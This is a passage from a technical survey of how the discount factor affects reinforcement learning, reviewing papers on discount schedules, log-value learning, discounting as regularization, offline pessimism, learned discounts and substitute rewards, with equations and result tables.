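Q-learning applies the same idea to actions. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and uses the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, as in Sparse Sampling, so the errors that feed back into Q, scaled by γ, tend to be overestimates. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from screen images, combines Q-learning with a deep network. It computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which slows this feedback but does not remove it.

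### Raising the discount during training

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started DQN with a low discount and raised it after every 250,000 steps:

γ_new = 1 − 0.98(1 − γ)

Each change lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. The discount reaches 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a starting value of about 0.95, so the horizon grows from 20 decisions to 100. They expected this to reduce instability early in training, when the estimates are least accurate. They also cited the argument that a low discount limits the number of candidate policies.

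They compared this schedule with a constant discount of 0.99, using five runs per game for the comparison at 20 million steps. In a further test, they started with twice the usual step size and reduced it by 2% each time they raised the discount.

| Game | Constant γ, 20M steps | Rising γ, 20M steps | Constant γ, 50M steps | Rising γ, 50M steps | Rising γ and falling step size, 50M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
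| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Space Invaders | – | – | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

The rising discount mainly sped up learning. In Q*bert, it took 20 million steps to reach a score that the constant discount needed 50 million steps to match. By 50 million steps, the rising discount was slightly behind in three of the six games. Combining it with a falling step size gave the best results in all six games, but no run paired a falling step size with a constant discount, so the step size alone may account for much of that gain. The experiments also didn't test a constant discount between 0.95 and 0.99, which might have worked as well as the schedule.

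The average for Seaquest is misleading. Two of the five runs with a rising discount scored above 11,000, while the other three scored about 2,600, less than any run with the constant discount. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low discount reduces exploration, so an agent can settle into a mediocre strategy and never discover parts of the game. When they raised the discount beyond 0.99 in Q*bert and Seaquest, the value estimates became far too high and the scores fell sharply.

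### Why very low discounts fail

Lowering the discount to 0.8 or even 0.5 to make learning more stable usually works badly with neural networks. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) found a cause other than the obvious one, that the agent becomes shortsighted. They studied separately how good the best policy is under a given discount and how hard that policy is to learn.

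To measure the quality of the best policy, they built small grid worlds in which the agent has 12 steps to collect objects and is scored on total undiscounted reward. In one world, the agent must accept a small penalty to reach a large reward, and high discounts do better. In another, low discounts do better even if the agent solves its discounted problem exactly. With a high discount, the agent goes to the large object first and runs out of time to collect the small one. With a low discount, it collects the small object on the way to the large one. The agent here has a different kind of limit, because its policy cannot depend on how many steps remain. An agent that knew how many steps remained and maximized the 12-step total would do at least as well.

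The learning experiment used a chain of 50 states in which going left is always best, whatever the discount, so shortsightedness cannot cause mistakes. The agent estimated values from features that each covered 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighboring states and could represent any set of values exactly. The program updated every state and action in turn for 110,000 rounds, which removed any effect of exploration. With features of width 1, which amount to a table, every discount worked. With wider, overlapping features, performance collapsed below a certain discount, and this threshold rose with feature width.

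Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that such failures come from how much action gaps differ from state to state, rather than from small gaps, which researchers often blame. The action gap of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions. When they multiplied all rewards by 100, which also made the gaps 100 times larger, performance hardly changed. It also changed little when they added 100 to all values, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values.

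A simplified chain, with no random movement and a single reward of 1 at the left end, shows how large these differences get. In a state i steps from the reward, going left is worth γ^(i−1). Going right and then turning back is worth γ^(i+1). The gap is therefore

γ^(i−1)(1 − γ²)

Moving 40 steps farther from the reward multiplies the gap by γ⁴⁰, which makes it 1.5 times smaller at γ = 0.99, 68 times smaller at 0.9, and about a trillion times smaller at 0.5. A learner that minimizes squared error treats an error of 0.001 the same everywhere, although this error is harmless near the reward and can reverse the choice of action far from it. Larger rewards do not help because they magnify the errors along with the gaps. Van Seijen and colleagues offer this account of squared error as a possible explanation that needs more testing.

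Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. In the simplified chain, the gap between the logarithms is

ln γ^(i−1) − ln γ^(i+1) = −2 ln γ

which is the same at every distance. The full method needs some additions. It adds a small constant, γ^k, before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. As a result, the agent can no longer distinguish values much smaller than γ^k, which correspond to rewards more than about k steps away. It learns positive and negative rewards separately, and it does part of the averaging over random outcomes before taking logarithms, since the average of several logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that under standard conditions the method converges to the same values as Q-learning. On the 50-state chain it worked at all discounts, which supports their hypothesis because the agent's goal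 had not changed.

They also built a logarithmic version of DQN. In tests on six Atari games, its best discount was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DQN, so the effective horizon fell from 100 decisions to 25. Discounts of 0.5 and 0.1 brought no further improvement, perhaps because the program's other settings had been chosen for 0.99.

### A lower discount as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a lower discount does within each update. When V depends on parameters θ, the temporal-difference update is

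θ ← θ + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]∇V(s)

where ∇V(s) lists how much V(s) changes with each parameter. Taking the factor γ/γ_eval out of the bracket gives

θ ← θ + α(γ/γ_eval)[(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − (γ_eval/γ)V(s)]∇V(s)

V(s′) now has the evaluation discount in front of it, as in ordinary learning with γ_eval, but the factor in front of V(s) is larger than 1. That term splits into two parts:

(γ_eval/γ)V(s) = V(s) + [(γ_eval − γ)/γ]V(s)

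With the new step size α′ = αγ/γ_eval, the update becomes

θ ← θ + α′[(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s)]∇V(s) − α′[(γ_eval − γ)/γ]V(s)∇V(s)

The gradient of V(s)² is 2V(s)∇V(s), so the last term is α′ times the gradient of

[(γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)] V(s)²

Learning with γ therefore makes exactly the same updates as learning with γ_eval, if the latter multiplies all rewards by γ_eval/γ and the step size by γ/γ_eval, and penalizes the squared value estimate. This holds at every step for any differentiable value function, including a neural network, so two learners that start with the same parameters and see the same data will always have matching parameters. Amit and colleagues prove similar results for targets that span several steps and for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the values of the agent's current policy.

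With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the equivalent learner multiplies rewards by 1.1 and the step size by 0.91, and its penalty is 0.05V(s)². A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 10 under γ = 0.9. If the estimate is already 10, the low-discount target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate doesn't change. For the equivalent learner, the bracketed term is 1.1 + 9.9 − 10 = 1, which raises the estimate, but the gradient of the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which lowers it by the same amount. Without the penalty, the estimate would climb toward 110. At γ = 0.5, the penalty is about ten times as strong as at 0.9.

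Penalties like this are a common defense against overfitting. The standard one, L2 regularization, penalizes the squares of the parameters. When values are stored in a table, the parameters are the values themselves, so L2 regularization and the penalty from a lower discount differ only in how they weight each state. The penalty from a lower discount applies each time a state appears in the data, so it is strong for common states, weak for rare ones and absent for states the agent has never seen. If all states appear equally often, the two penalties have the same form.

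The equivalence does not by itself show that a lower discount helps, because the penalty shrinks correct estimates as well as inflated ones.

### Tests on grids and simulated robots

Amit and colleagues first tested how well an agent estimates the values of a fixed policy. They used 4×4 grids with random transitions and one randomly placed high-reward goal. The agent took random actions in 50-step trajectories. They compared its estimates with the true values at γ_eval = 0.99, averaging over 1,000 random tasks per setting. With few trajectories, a lower guidance discount reduced the error significantly, even though it makes the estimates too low on average when rewards are never negative, as they were here. L2 regularization with the full discount helped about as much. The results were similar when they scored only the ranking of the states, which matters more for choosing actions.

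They then varied how evenly the data covered the states, drawing 400 transitions independently each time. A lower discount and L2 regularization both helped more when the coverage was close to uniform. The equivalence predicts this for a lower discount, because its penalty is weak for rare states. But L2 regularization penalizes rare states as much as common ones, and uneven data weakened it in the same way, so the weighting of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

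The third property was mixing time. With two trajectories of 50 steps, both methods helped more when mixing was slow. Amit and colleagues explain that a slowly mixing agent sees less of the task in the same number of steps, so its estimates are noisier. This is compatible with Kakade's result that short horizons suit tasks with fast mixing. Kakade bounded the loss from a short horizon when the goal is average reward, and that loss is smaller when mixing is fast. These tests instead measured the benefit of a short horizon when data are scarce, which was larger when mixing was slow.

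In the experiments on choosing actions, the agent went through five rounds of collecting short trajectories, estimating values with SARSA, and switching to the actions that looked best. A lower discount and L2 regularization again brought similar improvements, and less data called for an even lower discount or stronger regularization. Using both could work considerably better than using either alone.

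The results were less consistent in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control robots such as a four-legged "ant". Amit and colleagues trained TD3, a deep learning method for continuous movements, on at most 200,000 steps. They ran 20 random seeds per setting and scored each final policy by its undiscounted reward over 1,000 new episodes. Discounts of about 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, and lower discounts were generally better with fewer steps, although the pattern varied widely between robots.

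With a discount of 0.999, L2 regularization sometimes improved performance less than lowering the discount did and sometimes more, especially with little data. In a deep network, penalizing the weights is quite different from penalizing the values the network computes, so the close match seen in the tabular case no longer holds. Amit and colleagues recommend testing several discounts for each task and amount of data.

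### Fixed datasets and pessimism

An agent that learns while acting can try an action it has overrated and discover the error. An offline agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience, so such errors can persist. Most offline methods are therefore pessimistic. For instance, they lower the values of actions with uncertain outcomes or keep the policy close to the behavior in the data. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a lower discount factor can supplement this pessimism or partly replace it.

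For a method that is already pessimistic, they prove a bound of the familiar two-part form:

planning loss ≤ [2cR_max/(1−γ)²] · √(Cd³ζ/N) + R_max(γ_eval − γ)/[(1−γ)(1−γ_eval)]

N is the number of recorded transitions, d is the number of features that describe a state and action, c is a constant, and ζ is a logarithmic term. The new quantity, C, measures how poorly the data covers the situations that the best policy would lead to. Apart from the logarithmic term, quadrupling C has the same effect on the bound as losing three quarters of the data. Small datasets and poor coverage both favor a lower discount.

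The second result concerns pessimism itself. Suppose the agent plans for the evaluation discount but fears that after each step, with probability ε, the world will ignore its action and put it in the worst possible state. Its Bellman equation is then

V(s) = max_a { R(s, a) + γ_eval [(1−ε) Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a)V(s′) + ε min_x V(x)] }

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the problem reduces to ordinary planning with the discount (1−ε)γ_eval. Planning with a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99 leads to the same policy as preparing for a 4% chance of disaster at every step. With a discount of 0.9, the chance is 9%. This is close to the old interpretation of the discount as a constant risk that the task ends, except that here the risk exists only in the agent's planning.

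Such pessimism is crude because it assigns the same risk to an action that appears in the data a thousand times and one that never appears. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not expect a lower discount to match the best offline methods, but they prove that, with enough data, it can give a performance guarantee without any other form of pessimism. In that guarantee, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the discount approaches γ_eval as the dataset grows.

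Their main experiment trained three offline methods on 50 recordings of a moderately skilled simulated robot, plus as many as 100 recordings of random behavior. TD3+BC and BCQ keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, while COMBO also trains on data from a learned model. The lower discount was 0.95 in most cases and 0.9 in the others. Scores range roughly from 0 to 100, and each is the average of only three runs.

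| Robot and number of random recordings | TD3+BC, γ = 0.99 | TD3+BC, lower γ | BCQ, γ = 0.99 | BCQ, lower γ | COMBO, γ = 0.99 | COMBO, lower γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 26.1 | 65.5 |
| Walker2d, 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 18.6 | 52.1 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Hopper, 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 40.3 | 1.5 | 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 1.0 | 41.6 | 1.3 | 52.3 |
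| HalfCheetah, 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 40.2 | 42.1 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

For TD3+BC and BCQ on the first two robots, the lower discount lowers performance by up to 12 points with clean data but prevents a collapse when the data is noisy. It helps COMBO even without random recordings, which Hu and colleagues attribute to errors in the data that COMBO's model generates. On HalfCheetah, the discount makes little difference. In another test, the best discount for TD3+BC rose with the number of recordings, as expected from the bound.

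They also tested a lower discount with SAC, a method designed for agents that learn while acting. On recordings of experts using a simulated hand, the lower discount raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1 for spinning a pen and from 2.2 to 106.4 for opening a door, but left it near zero for moving a ball. They present this as a test without other pessimism, but their version of SAC used 50 value networks, and they list such ensembles among the pessimistic methods. These large gains therefore don't show that a lower discount would work alone.

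Lower discounts and other safeguards partly substitute for each other. When Hu and colleagues made TD3+BC imitate the data more strongly, its best discount generally rose. Even with a reward only at the end of the maze, a discount of 0.98 scored 45.7 in the largest maze, compared with 37.8 for 0.99. The two were nearly equal in the smallest maze.

### Learning the discount by gradient

Choosing a discount by trial and error requires many training runs. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent adjust it during a single run. After one temporal-difference update, the new parameters θ′ depend on γ in a simple way:

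dθ′/dγ = αV(s′)∇V(s)

The program can therefore calculate how a slightly different discount would have changed the parameters. It scores the new parameters on a separate batch of experience, using a fixed reference discount γ′, and moves γ in the direction that would have improved the score. This resembles the cross-validation of Jiang and colleagues, but it happens continuously while the agent learns.

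When the discount changes, values learned for the old discount are wrong for the new one. Xu and colleagues solve this by giving the network the current discount as an extra input. They tested the method on 57 Atari games with 200 million frames per game. The table gives the median score as a percentage of human performance, for games that begin at points taken from human play and for games that begin with a random number of idle steps.

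| Discount | Start from human play | Start after idle steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 144% | 192% |
| Fixed at 0.995 | 212% | 257% |
| Learned, γ′ = 0.99 | 233% | 281% |
| Learned, γ′ = 0.995 | 268% | 276% |

Raising the fixed discount from 0.99 to 0.995 alone produced more than half of the total gain in the first column. With this much experience, the longer horizon improved performance, whereas the 2015 DQN runs became unstable at discounts above 0.99. Learning the discount produced a further gain, but only when the network received it as an input. Without that input, the median in the first column was 183%, below the 212% reached with the fixed discount.

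The formula above covers only the immediate effect of γ on the parameters, and Xu and colleagues ignored later effects in their Atari experiments. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) notes that ignoring later effects biases the result, although practical methods have used this truncation successfully. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) constructs objectives that lie between the values for the learning and evaluation discounts, and reports that they improve performance.

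### Discounts that vary from state to state

A single discount is a compromise if some states have reliable value estimates and others do not. Xu and colleagues illustrated this with a chain of states whose rewards alternate between small, steady amounts and pure noise. Their method learned a high discount for the steady states and a low one for the noisy states. In early Atari tests, however, using different discounts for different states brought no significant benefit.

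*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with training a second network to choose a state-dependent discount, γ(s), that reduces the temporal-difference error, r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s). Because γ(s) is part of the target, the network can reduce the error by giving less weight to future values, without learning anything about the task. In a navigation task with a permitted range of 0.9 to 0.999, this training produced almost the same discount in every state, about 0.911. Without extra penalties to keep the discounts away from the limits, they all fell to 0.9.

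AdaGamma instead compares the one-step target with a return G computed over several steps with a separate reference discount. It minimizes the average of

[r + γ(s)V(s′) − G]²

For a single observation, the best γ(s) is (G − r)/V(s′). If r is 1, V(s′) is 50 and G is 49, the best γ(s) is 0.96. If V(s′) were 60 instead, it would be 0.8, which the program would raise to 0.9. If the value estimates were exact for the reference discount, the best γ(s) would on average equal that discount in every state. Differences between states therefore partly reflect errors in the value estimates, and the method relies less on V(s′) where it looks too high.

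Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to SAC and PPO and compared it with a fixed discount of 0.99, with five runs each. With SAC, the average score on a simulated humanoid rose from 5,371 to 6,908. On the four-legged ant it rose from 3,101 to 4,130, but the standard deviation across AdaGamma runs was 1,155, so that difference is uncertain. The gains with PPO were smaller. A fixed discount equal to AdaGamma's average did worse than AdaGamma on each of the three main tasks, so the benefit did not come just from a better fixed value.

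They also ran a four-week test on the delivery platform JD Logistics, where SAC decided which coupons to offer to about a million users. The half served by AdaGamma placed more additional orders per person than the half served by ordinary SAC, while the share of sales spent on coupons was almost identical. Such evidence from outside simulation is rare, but the test used only one version of SAC for comparison and does not show whether a better fixed discount would have done as well.

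### Tasks where a lower discount does not help

Lower discounts do not always speed up learning. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, studied tabular Q-learning on a 300-by-150 grid. The agent must reach a goal on the far side of a cliff, and occasional wind pushes it toward the edge. A fall brings a large penalty and sends the agent back to the start.

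With a low discount, the distant goal counts for little compared with a fall nearby, so the best route makes a long detour away from the cliff. With a high discount, the best route is shorter and riskier. But the agent took nearly the same time to learn at every discount, probably because the goal's value has to spread back through the table one state at a time, whatever the discount. Returning the agent to the start at random moments during training did speed up learning, without changing the final policy. In this task, the discount was therefore the wrong setting to adjust for a designer who wanted faster learning but the same route.

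Both high and low discounts can also have drawbacks on long tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent learns to adjust an optimization program's settings while it runs. Higher discounts made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. The most effective approach, measured by area under the learning curve, kept the usual discount of 0.99 and shifted the rewards instead.

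A lower discount does more direct harm when the agent decides how long the task lasts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Expert Factors*, trained an agent to write formulas that predict stock prices. It adds one symbol at a time and can stop whenever the formula is complete. Only then does it receive a reward, based on how well the predictions correlate with the actual prices. If r_T is the average reward for formulas of length T, the agent prefers length T to length T + 1 whenever

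r_T > γ r_{T+1}

With γ = 0.99, the agent prefers a formula of 10 symbols that earns 0.050 to one of 20 symbols that earns 0.055, because the ten extra steps reduce the longer formula's reward to 0.0497. More training data would not correct this preference for short formulas, because it is part of the agent's goal. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed it by setting γ to 1, and gave the agent intermediate rewards for matching parts of formulas written by experts.

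## Rewards rewritten to suit a short horizon, 2020 to 2025

Zhao and colleagues could set γ to 1 because their agent could learn with such a long horizon. An agent that cannot may keep its low discount factor if the designer changes its reward to make up for what discounting removes. Tessler and Mannor proposed this for the left-or-right task, and a short derivation shows that a suitable reward always exists.

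### Trading discount for reward

In the designer's problem, the Bellman equation multiplies the value of the next state by γ_eval. Splitting γ_eval into a lower discount γ and the remainder, γ_eval − γ, gives

V_opt(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + (γ_eval − γ) Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V_opt(s′) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V_opt(s′) ]

So far nothing has changed. Now treat the first two terms as a new reward:

R_new(s, a) = R(s, a) + (γ_eval − γ) Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V_opt(s′)

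This leaves the Bellman equation for a task with reward R_new and discount γ. For γ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so V_opt is also the optimal value function of the new task, and the same actions are optimal. The agent can plan with any lower discount, even 0, and still find the policy that is best under γ_eval.

In the left-or-right task with γ = 0.2 and γ_eval = 1, the remainder is 0.8. After going left the agent can still collect 0.5, so the first reward on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. After going right it can still collect 2, so the first reward on the right rises from 0 to 1.6. The second rewards stay the same because nothing follows them. Left is now worth 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and right is worth 1.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.0, so the agent goes right. These values equal the designer's undiscounted totals.

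Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, defined this kind of substitute task for any value estimate v, not just V_opt. They write the lower discount as κγ_eval, with κ between 0 and 1. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the resulting policy as a blend of searches of every depth, with weights that fall geometrically. In effect, the planner stops after each step with probability 1 − κ and uses v as its leaf evaluation. For γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99, the chance of stopping is 9% per step, and the search lasts 11 steps on average. In the pessimistic planning of Hu and colleagues, the same 9% was the chance of landing in the worst possible state, whereas here the agent receives the estimated value of the state it has reached.

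However, R_new contains V_opt, which the agent is trying to find. The lower the discount factor, the more of the solution the reward has to contain. At γ = 0, R_new(s, a) is the optimal value of action a, so the reward contains the whole solution.

One response is to start from a poor estimate and improve it. *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) solves the short-horizon task with the current estimate, uses the result to update the estimate, and repeats. If the estimate is wrong by at most e, each new reward is wrong by at most (γ_eval − γ)e, and over the short horizon these errors add up to at most

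e(γ_eval − γ)/(1−γ)

With discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, each round therefore leaves at most 90% of the error, and 22 rounds cut it to a tenth or less. Ordinary Bellman updates at 0.99 may take 230 passes to do the same. But each round requires solving a whole task with γ = 0.9, so total computation may not fall. The method is more attractive for a learner that becomes unstable at long horizons, because it only has to solve short-horizon tasks.

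### Starting from a rough guess

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer supply a guess h of each state's optimal value, based on knowledge of the task or on recorded behavior. The agent trains with the reward r + (γ_eval − γ)h(s′) and the discount γ. During training, γ rises to γ_eval and the guess drops out of the reward, so even a bad guess cannot bias the agent permanently. Setting h to 0 leaves the reward unchanged and gives ordinary discount regularization, which is thus equivalent to guessing that all states are worth the same.

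Earlier analyses bounded the planning loss from above. Cheng and colleagues give an exact formula for the value an agent loses from its starting state, as the sum of a regret and a bias. The regret measures how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones in the altered task, added up over the designer's horizon. The bias comes from solving the altered task instead of the true one:

bias = V_opt(s₀) − V_new(s₀) + (γ_eval − γ) E[ Σ_t γ_eval^(t−1) (h(s_t) − V_new(s_t)) ], for t = 1, 2, 3, …

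V_new is the optimal value function of the altered task, and s_t is the state the agent reaches after t steps. If h equals V_opt, V_new does too, and the bias is zero at every discount. Adding the same number to h in every state doesn't change the bias, so the bias depends only on the differences in h between states.

Suppose that h, after the best such shift, is within ε of V_opt everywhere. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bias is then at most

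ε(1−γ)²/(1−γ_eval)²

For discounts of 0.99 and 0.9 this is 100ε. It is a loose bound, since it still equals ε when γ = γ_eval and the bias is zero. An earlier line of their proof simplifies to a better one:

bias ≤ 2ε(γ_eval − γ)/(1−γ_eval)

This gives 18ε for the same discounts and falls to zero as γ reaches γ_eval. With plain discounting, h is 0 and the best shift is to the midpoint between the highest and lowest optimal values. If κ is the difference between those values, ε is κ/2 and the bound becomes κ(γ_eval − γ)/(1−γ_eval). The structural bound of Jiang, Singh and Tewari has the same form when actions have the greatest possible influence, although their κ uses the values under the lower discount. A guess therefore gives a smaller bound than no guess if its error varies less from state to state than the true values do.

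The guess must be more accurate when the discount factor is low. In the left-or-right task, suppose the guess is correct after going left but is x after going right, where the true value is 2. With γ = 0.2, the agent values right at 0.8x + 0.4 and left at 1, so it chooses correctly if x is above 0.75. With γ = 0.9, it values right at 0.1x + 1.8, so it chooses correctly if x is above −8.

Guesses that are too high and too low also cause different problems. Cheng and colleagues show that an underestimate matters only in states that the best policy visits, whereas an overestimate can do damage wherever it attracts the agent. They therefore recommend pessimistic guesses. A sufficient condition is that every state has an action for which

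R(s, a) + γ_eval Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) h(s′) ≥ h(s)

Then h never exceeds V_new, so the sum in the bias formula cannot be positive. The value function of any policy meets this condition, and so do the estimates of some pessimistic offline methods. Classical search algorithms such as A*, by contrast, need a guess that never understates what is achievable.

Pessimism alone is not enough, as Cheng and colleagues show with a chain of ten states. The best policy always goes right, past a penalty, and γ_eval is 0.9. With a discount of 0.45 and no guess, the agent is too shortsighted to do so. Using the shortsighted policy's values as the guess does not correct the mistake at 0.45. Using the values of a policy that moves at random does, although that policy earns even less from the starting state. Its values rise and fall along the chain much as the optimal values do, unlike the shortsighted policy's.

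Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. In one task, a robot arm received −1 per step until it reached a target, and the guess was based on its distance from the target. Ordinary SAC struggled to learn this task, and so did SAC when it used the same guess for potential-based shaping at the full discount. The agent that combined the guess with a lower discount learned much faster.

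For four other robots, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to predict returns from recordings of partly trained agents, and used its predictions as the guess. All four learned faster, although the gain was minor for one robot and another may have settled on a worse final policy. The guess was necessary, because lowering the discount without one brought no gain over a version of SAC that began by imitating the recordings. The short horizon was also necessary. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, performance was best when the guidance discount was 95% of the full discount and dropped when it was above 98%. The new method had an advantage in tuning, because Cheng and colleagues tuned SAC first and then tuned two more settings that only their method used.

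### Learning a reward from finished episodes

A designer who has no such guess can still compare episodes after they end. Tessler and Mannor learn the substitute reward from these comparisons, in tasks with a known number of steps where the designer measures performance by total undiscounted reward. They first prove that a suitable reward exists, using a finite-horizon version of the derivation above. The added term is (1−γ) times the optimal value of the next state with one fewer step remaining. That value depends on the time left, so the same state may need different rewards early and late in an episode.

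A second theorem covers the ranking of all trajectories, not only the best policy. For any γ above 0, some reward reproduces the designer's ranking. The proof divides the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. For γ = 0, the paper gives a counterexample in which no such reward exists. The agent can move from A to B and then to C or D, or move from A to E. The rewards for entering B, C, D and E are 0, 2, −1 and 1, so the trajectory through C should rank above the one that ends at E, and the one through D below it. With γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so the trajectories through C and D must have the same score because both start with the move to B. The agent can still make the right first choice, because the earlier derivation gives a reward of 2 for going to B and 1 for going to E.

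The two proofs lead to very different rewards for the left-or-right task with γ = 0.2:

| Reward | Left: first, second reward | Right: first, second reward | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Plus 0.8 times the next state's value | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.6, 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Divided by γᵗ | 0.5, 2.5 | 0, 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

There are infinitely many others, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the best policy. With perfect information, it doesn't matter which one the agent uses. But suppose the agent has too little data and estimates the designer's second reward on the right at 0.4 instead of 2. With the reward divided by γᵗ, it values going right at 0.4 and goes left. With the added value, it values going right at 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.68 and correctly goes right. However, this second reward works only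 if the designer's estimate of the next state's value is good enough, whereas the third requires no estimate.

Dividing by γᵗ therefore restores the long horizon and its problems. In an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the last reward would be about 23,000 times its original size. Tessler and Mannor also prove that the right substitute reward can make an agent less sensitive to errors in its transition probabilities, because those errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps instead of the whole episode. This result assumes the agent already has that reward.

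Their algorithm learns one from experience. It takes pairs of trajectory segments i and j and gives each segment a score S, the discounted sum of the learned rewards along it. It then estimates the probability that segment i earned more of the designer's reward as

exp(S_i) / [exp(S_i) + exp(S_j)]

Training adjusts the learned reward to raise this probability when i earned more and lower it otherwise. The agent receives only the learned reward. The comparisons do not require optimal values, but they are limited to behavior the agent has already tried.

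A small grid world shows how a substitute reward can help. The agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a wall on the right, but only −0.5 per step in a puddle on the way. If leaving the puddle means k more steps at −1 each, the discounted return is −0.5/(1−γ) for staying forever and −(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) for leaving. The agent leaves only if γᵏ is above 1/2. For k = 2, γ must be above 0.71, close to the threshold of about 0.7 that Tessler and Mannor report. Below the threshold, the agent stays in the puddle and collects −11 in total, while the best route collects −6.5. With the reward from their first theorem, computed from the known optimal values, even an agent with γ = 0 takes the best route.

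On Hopper, where the algorithm had to learn the reward, Tessler and Mannor compared it with TD3 trained on the designer's reward. They gave both agents the remaining time as an input and ran each five times per discount factor. The table gives the average total reward and its standard deviation.

| Guidance discount γ | Designer's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 ± 63 | 801 ± 510 |
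| 0.95 | 523 ± 66 | 970 ± 253 |
| 0.97 | 678 ± 6 | 2,266 ± 730 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 ± 654 | 2,996 ± 617 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 ± 369 | 3,097 ± 454 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 ± 246 | 3,405 ± 141 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 ± 106 | 3,161 ± 73 |
| 1 | 1,474 ± 608 | 1,331 ± 31 |

The learned reward more than tripled the score at γ = 0.97, where the agent was otherwise too shortsighted. It did not help at γ = 1, where the problem was unstable learning. A designer who can choose γ = 0.99 gains about 7% from the learned reward, which is within the variation between runs. The method also needs much more computation, partly because it processes whole segments instead of single steps. To limit the computation, Tessler and Mannor trained the reward on segments of at most 100 steps, although episodes could last 1,000. The extra computation is easier to justify if the designer can reuse the learned reward to train other agents.

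### Learning the reward and the discount together

Tessler and Mannor fix the discount and accept any reward that ranks the trajectories correctly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, learn both at once and prefer rewards that work with a low discount. Their designer has a primary reward, which defines success but may be rare, and an auxiliary reward, which expresses a hunch about how to succeed. The agent trains on a combination of the two:

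r(s, a) = φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) · primary reward + φ₃(s) · auxiliary reward

An inner learner finds a policy for the current weights and discount. An outer one changes the weights and the discount to maximize

J − λγ

where J is the policy's score on the primary reward and λ sets a price on a high discount. This extends the optimal reward problem of Singh, Lewis and Sorg. Without the price, many solutions tie, including the one that ignores the auxiliary reward. The price favors rewards that indicate the right action immediately, since other rewards cannot produce a high J at a low discount. In CartPole, where J can reach 500, Gupta and colleagues set λ to 4, so lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.5 is worth only about 2 points. The price therefore decides mainly between rewards that lead to almost equally good policies.

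The outer learner needs to know how a change in the reward affects the policy at the end of training. Xu and colleagues had considered the effect on a single update. Gupta and colleagues start from the fact that training has settled when its average update, Δ, is 0. If the weights φ change slightly, the policy's parameters θ must change so that Δ stays at 0:

(∂Δ/∂θ) dθ + (∂Δ/∂φ) dφ = 0, so dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂Δ/∂φ)

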